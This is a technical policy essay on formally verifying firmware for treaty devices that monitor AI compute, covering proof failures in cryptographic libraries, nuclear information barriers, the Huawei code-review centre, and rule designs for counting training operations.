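A similar pattern appeared in 2026 in two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, libcrux and hpke-rs. Kobeissi, who works for the cryptographic auditing firm Symbolic Software, reports nine vulnerabilities in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. The share in unverified code is 69%, the same as in the 2017 study. With so few bugs, the match may be a coincidence, and reviewers probably look hardest where they expect mistakes.

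Cryspen has confirmed several of the defects in unverified code. The most serious was in hpke-rs, a library that encrypts messages. It numbered each message with a 32-bit counter to keep the encryption inputs unique. According to RustSec (2026), a database of flaws in Rust software, the counter silently returned to zero after 2³² messages, so the library began to reuse those inputs. RustSec rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to Cryspen's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, Kobeissi reported the flaw and the library now uses a 64-bit counter.

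At a million messages a second, a 32-bit counter runs out in 72 minutes. Google found that the TDX Module also fails to check whether one of its counters has run out, but that counter has 64 bits, and Google estimated that an attacker would need more than 2,000 years to exhaust it. A treaty specification should therefore state how long each counter must last, because a requirement to "increase by one" would allow either design.

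The errors in libcrux's specifications are more awkward for supporters of formal verification. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes one in ML-KEM, which shortens some numbers to *d* binary digits and later expands each shortened number *y* to approximately its original value:

expand(*y*) = ⌊(3,329 · *y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋

The formula adds 2^(*d*−1), half the divisor, to round to the nearest whole number. The specification instead added 1,664, which is the right amount when dividing by 3,329. For *d* = 4 and *y* = 0, the correct answer is ⌊8/16⌋ = 0, but the specification gives ⌊1,664/16⌋ = 104.

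The program used the correct formula, while the specification had contained the wrong one since August 2024. A complete proof would have failed and revealed the mismatch, but the build settings made the checker accept the proof connecting the program to the specification without examining it. The specification also omitted an encryption step that the program performed correctly. Running the specification on a single official test case would probably have exposed the omission.

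Symbolic Software slightly overstates the first error when it says that the specification is wrong for every input at all five values of *d* that matter. When *d* is 11, the two formulas disagree for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and both give 0 for an input of 0. Anyone can check this by hand, which is a good reason for parties to publish their specifications.

The third finding was a false lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in one bit. The standard build skipped slow proofs, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process that ran them. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as fully verified.

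Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, published the company's account on the same day as these findings. He wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. For the two specification errors, this is correct if "code" means the program that users run. He also wrote that Cryspen must reverify all the code before it accepts any change, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips slow proofs. He describes libcrux as young and in pre-release. He says that across many projects he has repeatedly seen bugs in unverified parts while large verified parts had none. In nine years of HACL*, his team found errors in the specifications twice.

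Cryspen said it would make its documentation more precise. Its *libcrux 0.0.4* explains that, since February 2026, the company's policy has been to issue a security advisory for every release that fixes bugs. Symbolic Software also has an interest in the dispute, because it released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. But it quotes public source code in its claims about the specifications, so readers can check them without relying on either company.

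Symbolic Software (2026) found two places where libcrux's running code for checking ML-DSA signatures departed from the standard. Cryspen fixed both in March 2026. Such departures do not necessarily let anyone forge a signature, but they matter here because a treaty device would use the same sort of code to decide which firmware to accept.

That report also describes a false assumption about a multiplication instruction, which several proofs relied on. One false assumption can make a proof worthless. If the assumptions imply both that a product is 5 and that it is 6, then 5 equals 6, and a proof assistant will accept a proof of any statement. Reviewers therefore need a complete list of the assumptions behind a proof, and should test each assumption about hardware on a real processor, as AWS does for s2n-bignum.

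Kobeissi found the same types of failure when he compared Cryspen's work with AWS's verified cryptography. The projects differed mainly in how systematically they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran every proof automatically. A treaty could require both practices. Each government should run every proof itself, with no module exempt, before it signs the firmware.

### Physical attacks

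A software proof describes how a program changes memory and registers, but it usually leaves out the processor's temperature, voltage, power use and exact timing. A proof that omits these doesn't rule out attacks that exploit them, even if it covers every line of code.

Aktas and colleagues considered Rowhammer a significant risk to TDX. In this attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. They also noted that the first version of TDX did not protect against a physical attacker who replaces the contents of memory with an older copy. They did not examine malicious hardware because they had no machines to test. The 2026 review excluded attacks that observe which memory addresses a virtual machine uses, although the team knew they were a risk.

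Cloud companies can partly accept these gaps because they guard their own buildings. Under a treaty, the state that controls the building may be the attacker, so the sealed enclosure has to provide the protection that the proofs cannot.

### Proofs that include the processor

Designers can at least prove that the program and the processor's digital design work together. *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Rosemeyer, 2025) does this for part of a small operating system. The processor is a variant of Ibex, the open-source core in OpenTitan, that adds CHERI's hardware-checked capabilities.

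Rosemeyer studied a routine that opens sealed capabilities, which a program can hold but not use. The routine opens them with a powerful capability of its own. She wanted to prove that once the routine finishes, other programs cannot use this capability or anything derived from it.

Her proofs use the processor's register-transfer design, the detailed description from which engineers produce the physical circuit. The compiled program runs on this design one clock cycle at a time inside a model checker. Nobody has to trust the compiler or a separate model of the instruction set. The model checker uses a method called *k*-induction, which proves a property P in two steps:

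1. P holds in the first *k* states of every run.
2. Whenever P holds in *k* consecutive states, it also holds in the next state.

Together, these steps show that P always holds. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary induction. A larger *k* helps when a single clock cycle contains too little information to determine what happens next.

The work uncovered a previously unknown bug that could leak a pointer to the opened object if an error interrupted the routine. Rosemeyer completed the proof for this routine but obtained only partial results for the code that switches between threads. In her experiments, checking time grew roughly in proportion to program length, which is encouraging for small firmware. However, the model checker is a commercial product, so governments would probably want a second tool to confirm its results.

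In 2021, a group at MIT published a proof that covered both the software and the processor of a lightbulb controlled over a network. Rosemeyer's belief that no earlier project had verified compiled code running directly on verified hardware therefore seems too strong. However, the MIT group used a processor written to be verified, while Rosemeyer used an existing industrial design.

A proof of this kind can also cover some timing leaks, because the design determines what the processor does in each cycle. It cannot show that the factory built the circuit correctly, or that the circuit behaves normally when someone disturbs its voltage. Large processors also have far more states to check. For a guarantee processor, these limits favour handling the keys, the counter and update approval on a small core with simple timing, and running heavy calculations on a separate processor.

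### Which failures a proof removes, moves or leaves

A proof can remove a failure by making it impossible in the code, but it has only moved the failure if the same mistake can still occur in a specification, an assumption or a tool's settings.

| Kind of failure | Example | Effect of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limits and out-of-bounds reads | TDX Module, 2023 and 2026 | Removes it from the covered code |
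| Calls that are safe alone but unsafe together | Changed settings during live migration | Removes it if the theorem covers sequences of calls |
| Faulty design | Circular trust in live migration | Moves it to the specification, unless a security theorem rules it out |
| Misreading of a standard | Rounding in libcrux | Moves it to the specification |
| False assumption or skipped proof | Multiplication and 12-bit numbers in libcrux | Introduces a new place for mistakes |
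| Error in connecting code | Message counter in hpke-rs | Leaves it, unless the proof also covers that code |
| Speculative leak | Three TDX vulnerabilities of 2026 | Leaves it, unless the proof includes the processor's design |
| Physical attack or altered chip | Rowhammer | Leaves it |

Moving a failure from the code to the specification is still worthwhile if the specification is easier to inspect. The rounding error was in a single line of a public specification, and a test with zero would have revealed it. The lost carry in elliptic-curve code, by contrast, could go undetected through centuries of random testing. But someone has to read and test the specification. The rounding error remained for 18 months in an open project whose developers are experts in formal verification, so treaty parties should assign people to this task instead of assuming that publication will attract them.

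## Case reports: inspections between parties that distrust each other

The information barrier, a device from nuclear arms control, is a close relative of the guarantee processor. If a treaty obliges a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors will want to know that each object is a warhead and not a dummy. Radiation measurements can help, but they also reveal the amount and arrangement of the plutonium or uranium inside. An information barrier takes the measurement, analyses it inside a closed box and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

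Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why both sides must trust the measuring device. The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the device cannot leak secrets, even if it malfunctions. The inspector must be sure that the result comes from the real measurement and that the host has not hidden a switch that turns a fail into a pass. These needs conflict because the inspector would like to take the device apart afterwards, but the host will object since it may then hold secret data. Kütt and Glaser concluded that after thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a device that satisfied both sides.

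Complexity was part of the trouble. Most teams wanted a simple device, but few built one. In a joint programme with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, American researchers used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine it, and a later American design ran Windows XP.

### The UK–Norway device

The United Kingdom and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. No nuclear-armed state had previously worked on this problem with a non-nuclear state, and the UK could not reveal weapon secrets to Norway. Early versions detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapon material. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported the first field test, in which the partners tried two prototypes at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway in June 2009.

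Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that the later version checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a plutonium sample is above an agreed threshold. The device does not reveal the exact ratio because the host may consider it secret. It is light, runs on batteries and uses standard commercial parts, including an 8-bit microcontroller with a 16 MHz clock. Its designers have published most of the circuit diagrams and software.

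In 2012 the team measured plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. They improved the calculation and tested it on internationally recognised standard samples in 2014. In these tests the team could compare each answer with a known sample, but an inspector with a sealed container would have to decide whether a fail meant a fake warhead or an ordinary measurement error. The partners had not solved that problem by 2015, and they described the device as a research tool.

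The team wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly language, to find out which version a suspicious party could check more easily. Ada is easier to read, but the reader has to trust the compiler, which assembly avoids. The 2015 paper does not report which version was easier to check.

A few researchers have applied formal methods to devices like this. *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) describes one way to use them on the software from the UK–Norway work. Peterson (2024), at an American national laboratory, reports tests of several tools on the kind of code a radiation detector would run in *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software & Firmware*. He is looking for a tool that gives high confidence without requiring too much effort for arms-control projects to use it.

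The partners also rehearsed inspections. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, Norwegians played the inspectors. They had to plan how to use a radiation detector with a barrier, but their hosts, who had orders to put security first, gave them no building plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. The inspectors could not tell whether the host could fake the radiation reaching the detector, so they left without a suitable inspection strategy. Better code inside the barrier would not have helped them. Inspectors of AI chips would have the same problem if they could not see how a guarantee processor connects to its chip.

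Norway and the United Kingdom found it elaborate and slow to authenticate equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guard it so that it stayed authentic. They recommend that the parties design the device together from a thorough specification. This specification would cover the data the device collects, the analysis it performs and every aspect of its hardware and software, and a formal proof would need much of the same information.

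### A barrier built on a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser tried to simplify the hardware as well. Their barrier, IBX II, is an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s with two added circuit boards. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip at high resolution, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser doubt that any other microprocessor is better understood at this level.

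They also argue that nobody designing a chip in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor against a warhead inspection system that did not yet exist, and that any accidental weakness would probably have been found by now.

The barrier compares each warhead with a template, a measurement taken from a warhead that the inspector already accepts as real. It works as follows:

1. A detector produces a voltage pulse for each gamma ray, and one of the boards converts the height of the pulse into a number from 0 to 255.
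2. The program counts how often each number occurs until it has recorded 262,144 pulses, which takes two to three minutes.
3. It corrects the scale using a known signal from thorium welding rods wrapped around the detector.
4. It merges the 256 counts into 12 bins and compares them with the template.

The comparison is a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in bin *i*, Tᵢ is the count in the template, and the sum covers all 12 bins. The item passes if χ² is below an agreed threshold, which Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set at 100 for their tests. An average bin holds about 21,800 counts, so a difference of 1,500 counts (7%) in a bin of that size would add 103 to χ², and the item would fail. Random variation adds only about 1 per bin.

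For the tests, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added stood in for the fake. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the scores of the two groups were clearly separate. The cobalt-only measurements appear to be the same 150 that they averaged to make the template, which would make the result look very slightly better than it should. They did not test the device on plutonium or a warhead.

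The program takes about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. A 6502 instruction takes one to three bytes, so it has perhaps 2,000 instructions, which one person could read in a few days. The reader would also have to check the Apple's built-in software, unless a purpose-built computer replaced it.

Kütt and Glaser argue that such limited hardware makes it extremely difficult to include a usable backdoor. This seems too strong for software. A hidden switch that passes any item when one channel contains a particular count needs only three instructions, which take up seven bytes on a 6502 and fit easily in a small program. The limited hardware does make a backdoor easier to find, because a reviewer who has to account for every one of 4,000 bytes is likely to notice the extra seven.

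The argument from age also has limits. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could supply a new, altered chip. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm a chip's design with X-ray microscopy or to establish its age. The boards also use newer components, such as a ready-made high-voltage module, although separate parts could replace it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) objects that vintage computers still run stored software, which someone has to authenticate. It proposes an analogue circuit instead, which distinguished highly enriched uranium from a hoax made of depleted uranium. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes another project, which keeps a reprogrammable device but supplies the hardware and firmware separately.

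None of these barriers could sit in the data path of an AI chip. The 6502 takes about 50 microseconds to record one pulse as a single byte. In that time, a link running at the 800 gigabits a second that Petrie and Aarne want would carry 5 megabytes. An information barrier also performs one fixed check, whereas a guarantee processor has to verify signatures and accept new rules. But a very simple processor might be suitable for approving firmware updates, since these are rare and can each take a few minutes.

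### Huawei's source code in Banbury

The longest well-documented review of one country's code on behalf of another government took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied much of the equipment in British telephone networks, opened the centre in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owns the centre, but the staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chairs the board that oversees the work, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Accountants from Ernst & Young check every year that Huawei's headquarters does not interfere.

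According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, and both the government and Huawei had approved its new building, which could hold all of Huawei's source code. That year the staff evaluated 39 products, about one person-year each, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues.

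The inspectors could not establish that the code they read was the code in use. To check this, the centre has to compile the source itself and show that the result is equivalent to the program Huawei ships. Huawei's build process made this impractical at scale. Some of its compilers could produce different output from the same source, and the build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds. After years of work, the centre had one product with a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with their other equipment.

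The code was also hard to read. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

Some names in the code made unsafe calls look safe. The copying function `memcpy` does not check whether the destination is large enough, so Huawei's rules required safer versions that also take the destination's size. The reviewers found a definition of `SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy` that discarded the size and called `memcpy`. The board wrote that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

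The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. By 2019 the board offered only "limited assurance", based largely on the centre's accumulated knowledge of the defects. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but a reviewer who finds several hundred ordinary mistakes is unlikely to recognise a backdoor disguised as another one.

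Huawei rejected a 2016 report by the centre that described many of the build problems. In 2018 it promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering, but the board saw no detailed plan. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported more progress. The centre had matched eight builds to their source code, although each match was still a special project. Huawei also introduced another major problem while fixing a set of critical flaws in its broadband equipment. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre had reported. These fixes had not changed how it produced new code, and the board still found "no overall improvement" in the quality of the software during 2020.

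Huawei's equipment kept changing, which made the centre's work harder. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station for four operators. American sanctions delayed some of the centre's tools, and Huawei began to replace American components, which meant more hardware to examine. A treaty would need to exempt its auditors' equipment from such controls. Public scrutiny was also interrupted when the next annual report went unpublished for nearly two years, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

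A guarantee processor would be a far smaller task. On one circuit board in the 4G base station, the centre counted about 9,600 direct calls to functions that copy or format data, nearly as many as there are lines of verified code in seL4. The parties could also require from the start a build that always produces the same bytes, which is much easier than adding one to an old program. Each government could then compile the source and compare the result with the firmware on a device.

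### What a proof changes for a suspicious auditor

The staff in Banbury had to judge each piece of code they read. If the code comes with a machine-checked proof, an auditor can leave much of that work to a proof checker, provided the checker is trustworthy.

A proof assistant such as Isabelle or HOL Light can be trusted because of its small core. It stores theorems as a special type of data that only the core can create, using a short list of logical rules. One of Isabelle's rules takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B". Everything outside the core, including automatic provers and scripts from a rival government, has to build its proofs from these rules. A malicious script can waste time, but it cannot create a false theorem unless the core has a bug.

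A government's experts could read HOL Light's 400-line core in a morning, but they would also have to trust the compiler that translates it and the computer that runs it. Candle, a version of HOL Light, reduces this problem with a correctness proof that extends to its own machine code.

Governments can also check a proof with a separate program. The proof assistant records each logical step, and the second program, which another country may have written in a different programming language, checks those steps. A false proof would then pass only if both programs had bugs that let it through. The record of a proof as long as seL4's would be very large, so seL4's developers might have to adapt their tools first.

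A specification can contain the same kind of misleading name as Huawei's function, and a proof checker would not detect it. Suppose a theorem states that the firmware signs a report only if the operation count satisfies `within_limit`. If the definition of `within_limit` ignores the limit and always returns True, the theorem is true but doesn't restrict which reports the firmware signs. Auditors therefore have to trace every term in the theorem back to its definition.

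They also have to check the hardware model and the list of assumptions. Proof assistants can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, but some assumptions, such as those about the processor's caches in seL4, appear only in the documentation.

The benefit grows when the code changes. If the five versions of Huawei's base station had all come with proofs of the same specification for the same hardware model, the centre could have read the specification once and run the checker five times. A treaty body could likewise accept a faster or repaired version of the firmware without reading the new code, as long as the specification and assumptions stayed the same.

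### Hours to read a 10,000-line kernel

The audit burden can be estimated from published reading speeds. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied programmers on a training course who reviewed their own code. Those who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half the defects.

A kernel like seL4 might have 10,000 lines of proved C and another 1,540 lines of unproved boot code and assembly. In 2009, seL4's specification was about 65% as long as the C it covered, so at the same ratio this kernel's specification would be about 6,500 lines. The estimate assumes that one person reads everything once and takes as long to read a line of specification as a line of code.

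A rate of 200 lines an hour is probably too fast for someone looking for flaws that a hostile state could exploit. Google's 2025 review of Intel's TDX Module suggests a slower rate. If the module has about 50,000 lines and all five authors worked on it full time for five months, at 1,600 hours a year, they covered about 15 lines an hour, including the time they spent on experiments and tests.

| What the auditor reads | Lines | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Hours at 15 lines an hour |
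|---|---|---|---|
| Without a proof: all the code | 11,540 | 58 | 769 |
| With a proof: specification and unproved code | 8,040 | 40 | 536 |

The proof saves about 30% of the reading, but even this saving is uncertain. If each line of the specification takes twice as long to understand as a line of C, the auditor with the proof needs 73 hours at the faster rate, longer than reading all the code would take. The table also leaves out the hardware model, the theorem statements and the list of assumptions. An auditor who cares only about isolation could skip much of the specification and read just the definitions used in the integrity and confidentiality theorems.

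Formal verification saves more reading when the code is cryptographic. At 200 lines an hour, reading the code for the four algorithms that Ho and colleagues verified would take 53 hours, while reading the specification would take 6.

For a kernel, the main benefit of a proof over reading the code is that it catches bugs readers would miss. The seL4 proof exposed 144 bugs that earlier testing had missed. If each reader independently found 55% of the bugs that remained, one reader would leave 65 of those 144, and three would leave 13. Real readers tend to overlook the same difficult passages, and a saboteur would choose a flaw that readers are likely to miss, so more bugs would probably remain. If its assumptions hold, a proof leaves no bugs of the kind it rules out in the code it covers.

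Even at the slower rate, reading the specification and the unproved code takes about a third of a person-year. Several governments could each do this independently with far less work than the original proof took. They could also have a second team read the same material, which would have been infeasible for the products in Banbury.

### States without their own auditors

Finding qualified people may matter more than money. The centre in Banbury had to recruit from a small pool of specialists who could obtain a security clearance, and the board repeatedly warned that hiring would be difficult. Experts who can judge a specification in Isabelle are much rarer, and many countries that might join an AI treaty probably have none they could assign.

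Any of these countries could still run a proof checker and compare the firmware on a device with the proved version, since neither task needs much equipment or specialist knowledge. But a country without experts would have to rely on others to judge whether the specification was right.

Norway and the United Kingdom recognised a similar gap in nuclear verification. They invited 12 other states without nuclear weapons to a workshop in 2011, and from 2013 ran exercises for students from countries including Egypt, South Africa and Russia. Their colleagues at King's College London distinguish confidence, which is a judgement based on evidence, from trust, which is a belief about someone's intentions. A country that depends on foreign auditors has to replace some of its confidence with trust.

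American and Chinese auditors might both approve firmware containing a rule that let their two countries, acting together, switch off chips in every other country. Neither would knowingly accept a flaw that helped only the other, but this rule would benefit both. Smaller states would do better to pool their money and hire their own auditors to check the specification for such rules.

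## Flexible monitoring rules and the trusted code they add

When a treaty's rules change, which parts of the firmware auditors must examine again depends mostly on how the device stores its rules. Designers could write a limit of 10^26 operations per model into the program, keep it as a setting, express it in a small rule language, or supply it as a complete new program.

### Four ways to put a rule in a device

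A fixed rule is built into the firmware, or even the chip. Ansari puts Petrie's licensing circuit at about 9,000 logic gates, which a small team could examine completely. A proof of such a device covers the rule too, so the device reliably performs the one check it was built for. Any other check needs a new version and a new proof. Petrie's circuit stores its public keys in read-only memory, so if someone stole a private key, the parties would have to replace the chips unless the chips already held a spare public key.

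A rule with adjustable parameters keeps the same program but reads some values from a signed settings file. The proof has to hold for every value the file may contain. For a limit L, the property would be:

For every L from 1 to the agreed maximum, the device reports a breach exactly when the total exceeds L.

The parties can then change L without proving anything again. The agreed maximum matters because a device that stores the total in 12 bytes cannot count past about 7.9 × 10^28, so a limit of 10^29 would never trigger a report. An attempt to prove the property for all values of L would fail and reveal this. However, parameters only adjust a condition that the designers anticipated, so no setting can turn a limit on operations into a ban on certain training data.

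The parties write each rule as a short text in a restricted language, and an interpreter in the firmware carries it out. The designers prove once that the interpreter follows the language's definition for every possible rule. Adding a rule does not affect that proof, but someone still has to check that the new rule matches the treaty.

A general program can check anything computable from the device's measurements. It runs on an isolation kernel, whose proofs hold no matter what the program does.

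A monitoring rule is trusted code in all four designs, because isolation protects the signing key from a faulty rule but does not make the rule's verdict correct. Suppose a new program adds up the operations of 100,000 chips in an 8-byte number, which soon overflows. The program accesses only its own memory, so every isolation theorem still holds. But the total it passes to the signer is millions of times too low, and the signer produces a valid signature for a false report.

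Isolation does limit the damage, because the faulty program cannot interfere with its own replacement. If each report includes a hash of the rule that produced it, inspectors can tell which verdicts to doubt, and a corrected rule can be run on any logs the device has kept. This helps little if the device was supposed to block the workload, because the workload has already run.

### Counting operations across chips

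Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a count of all the operations that could have contributed to a model. They assume that the guarantee processor can count its own chip's operations. It might do so from performance counters, the code sent to the chip, or power use. The method has four steps:

1. The owner switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The guarantee processor chooses a new session ID and sets the count for that ID to zero.
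3. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log, which lists every session ID it knows and the count for each.
4. The receiving processor merges that log with its own. It adds any IDs it lacks, and where both logs have an ID, it keeps the higher count.

The merging step is very short:

```
def merge(log, received):
    for source, count in received.items():
        log[source] = max(log.get(source, 0), count)
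```

The total for any piece of data is the sum of the counts in the log. In this example, chip A continues working while it waits for chip B:

| Event | Log on A | Log on B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A: 2,500 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
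| B sends its result to A | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

A's total of 3,500 is correct, but a device that kept only one running total could not get this right. If it added incoming totals to its own, it would count shared work twice, as in the earlier example where 3,000 operations became 5,000. If it kept the higher total, it would miss independent work. For two chips that had each performed 2,000 operations on separate data, it would record 2,000 instead of 4,000.

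The proof that separate counts work is also short. Assume that everything a chip has done during a session could influence whatever it sends next. Data from that chip then carries the influence of its first *n* operations. If one message carries the influence of the first 2,000 operations and another carries the influence of the first 2,500, together they carry the influence of the first 2,500, because the shorter sequence is part of the longer one. The higher count is therefore correct for each source. Message order and duplicate messages don't change the result.

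Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID, 12 bytes for the count and one bit to show whether the source is a chip or outside data. A million sources take up about 30 megabytes. That is more than 400 times the memory that VRASED's prototype processor can address, so even this simple rule needs more memory than the smallest security chips have. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant beside the gigabytes that AI chips exchange. It would add 3% to a one-gigabyte message but quadruple the size of a 10-megabyte one. They suggest devices in the middle of the network could summarise groups of chips. This would save space, but the summarising code would need its own proof.

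The proof of merging also depends on things outside the merging code. If an owner could make 1,000 devices choose the same session ID, the log would treat them as one source and keep only the highest count, hiding up to 99.9% of the work. The random number generator is therefore part of the trusted code, although adding each device's permanent identity to its session ID would be a simple precaution. The chip must also stay off long enough for its memory to fade, or a partly trained model could survive the restart while the count went back to zero.

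The device sends the log before the message. If the message is long, the chip may then perform more operations that affect its end. The device can add a margin to its declared count and stop the message if the chip exceeds that total. It also has to hold back incoming data until the message is complete. The margin does not build up as data moves between chips, because each receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts.

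Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log may miss one kind of work. If a chip tries to generate useful training examples, fails, and sends nothing, its operations never enter another chip's log, even though the search it was part of helped produce the final training data.

### Data from outside the device

The easiest way to cheat is probably to disguise earlier work as ordinary data, as in the example above, where the owner kept training a saved model but presented it as a new run. The log method can close this gap by attaching a signed copy of the log to exported data, so that the device can merge that log when the data comes back. If the owner removes the log, the device treats the data as unexplained and records its hash and size.

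Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to deal with unexplained data. An auditor could inspect a sample and certify that people produced it, or the owner could prove that the data is old, for instance by showing that its hash appeared in a public record several months earlier. They say that with a three-month delay, an owner would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations in runs of 10^26. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays alone guarantee 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves. They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough against workloads running in parallel. Small inputs, such as messages from users, could enter freely as long as the device kept a running total of their size.

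Most of this rule fits the design with adjustable parameters, because the limit, the delay and the allowance for small inputs can all be settings. Changing them would not invalidate the proof of merging. But the auditor's certificate adds another key that the parties must trust, and no proof can show that the auditor was right about who wrote the data.

### Checking a declared compute graph

A total count of operations treats them all alike, but checking rules about how someone trains a model requires knowing what the operations were. Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research focus on the compute graph, a record of each operation and the data it used and produced. A device can use this record to trace any result back through the steps that led to it.

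An owner can declare the whole graph before the work starts, which lets the device reject a forbidden workload in advance. This works when the sequence of operations is fixed, but not for many mixture-of-experts models, because these choose which parts of the network to use for each input. The owner can instead declare each operation as it happens. Rice's theorem says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Declaring operations as they happen avoids this problem because a log of completed operations contains no untried branches to analyse.

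Checking a graph adds much more trusted code than merging logs does:

| Part | Task | Possible result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Read declarations from the owner's software | A malformed declaration takes over the checking program |
| Library of operations | Define each permitted calculation | The device accepts a wrong result |
| Sampling check | Repeat a random part of each calculation | The owner falsifies results that the check never selects |
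| Transfer check | Confirm that data moved between chips as declared | Two parts of one workload look unrelated |
| Graph builder | Combine the records from all devices | A gap hides forbidden work |
| Classifier | Decide whether the graph breaks a rule | A forbidden workload passes |

The parser needs particular care because the owner controls everything it reads. Petrie and Aarne consider letting owners describe operations in a general language such as C, but note that this would have security implications. A fixed library of operations would be much easier to prove correct. It might also be fairly small, because AI chips support only a limited set of basic operations. When developers began to use a new operation, the parties would have to add it to the library and prove the addition correct.

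The sampling check must account for rounding. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. An AI chip may add numbers in a different order from the guarantee processor, so an honest result can fail an exact comparison. The device must either fix the order of addition or allow a margin of error, and the specification would have to show that an owner cannot use that margin to hide useful work. Baker and colleagues think engineers can control the sources of such variation without much new research.

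The graph's size is a greater obstacle. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 kilobytes a second per chip, the graph for 100,000 chips grows by one gigabyte a second. For a million chips it grows by 10 gigabytes a second, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write. No single device could store the whole graph, so each would have to summarise its part. The operation log is a summary of this kind, and it works because the rule only needs counts. A new rule may need details that the old summary discarded. The parties would then have to change the summarising code on every device and prove it correct again.

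Even an accurate graph may not show that the owner ran the declared training program. Low-level instructions look very different from the code that a developer writes, and Baker and colleagues call matching the two "an unsolved problem". They describe code that appears to train a model but overwrites it with finished values hidden in the "data". Copying numbers is a legitimate operation, and a sampling check would confirm that the chip had copied them correctly.

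### Why "reinforcement learning" is hard to specify

Petrie and Aarne list several properties that a classifier might check once it has a reliable graph. The number of connected chips and the total number of operations should be fairly straightforward to check. The classifier could also check whether the developer ran safety tests properly and whether a model is undergoing reinforcement learning, which means training on its own scored attempts at a task.

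A simplified version of the training step shows why the definition is difficult:

change to the model ∝ Σ wᵢ · ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is an answer, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change that would make the answer more likely, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that answer counts. In ordinary training on human answers, every weight can be 1. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers and the weights depend on their scores.

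If the developer gives good answers a weight of 1 and bad answers a weight of 0, the bad answers drop out of the sum, and the calculation is the same as ordinary training on a file of good answers. A developer could generate the answers, score them later on another computer, and then train on the best ones, and the training graph would contain nothing unusual.

A specification could instead forbid training on a model's own output, but that would also catch a developer who used a model to translate or tidy its training text. An exception for translation would require defining translation as a property of numbers on a chip. Tracking the origin of the data would help, but the scoring might happen outside the device, especially if people did it. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that knowing whether a developer used reinforcement learning would be very useful by itself. They hope that future research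 will connect training methods more closely with safety.

Without a specification, no one can prove that the verdict is right under any of the four designs. The parties could only test a classifier on examples. If the classifier is public, a hostile owner can privately run it on disguised workloads until one passes. If one disguise in 1,000 succeeds, the owner would need about 1,000 attempts on average. Keeping the classifier secret would prevent this for a while, but it would conflict with the requirement that every party can read the firmware.

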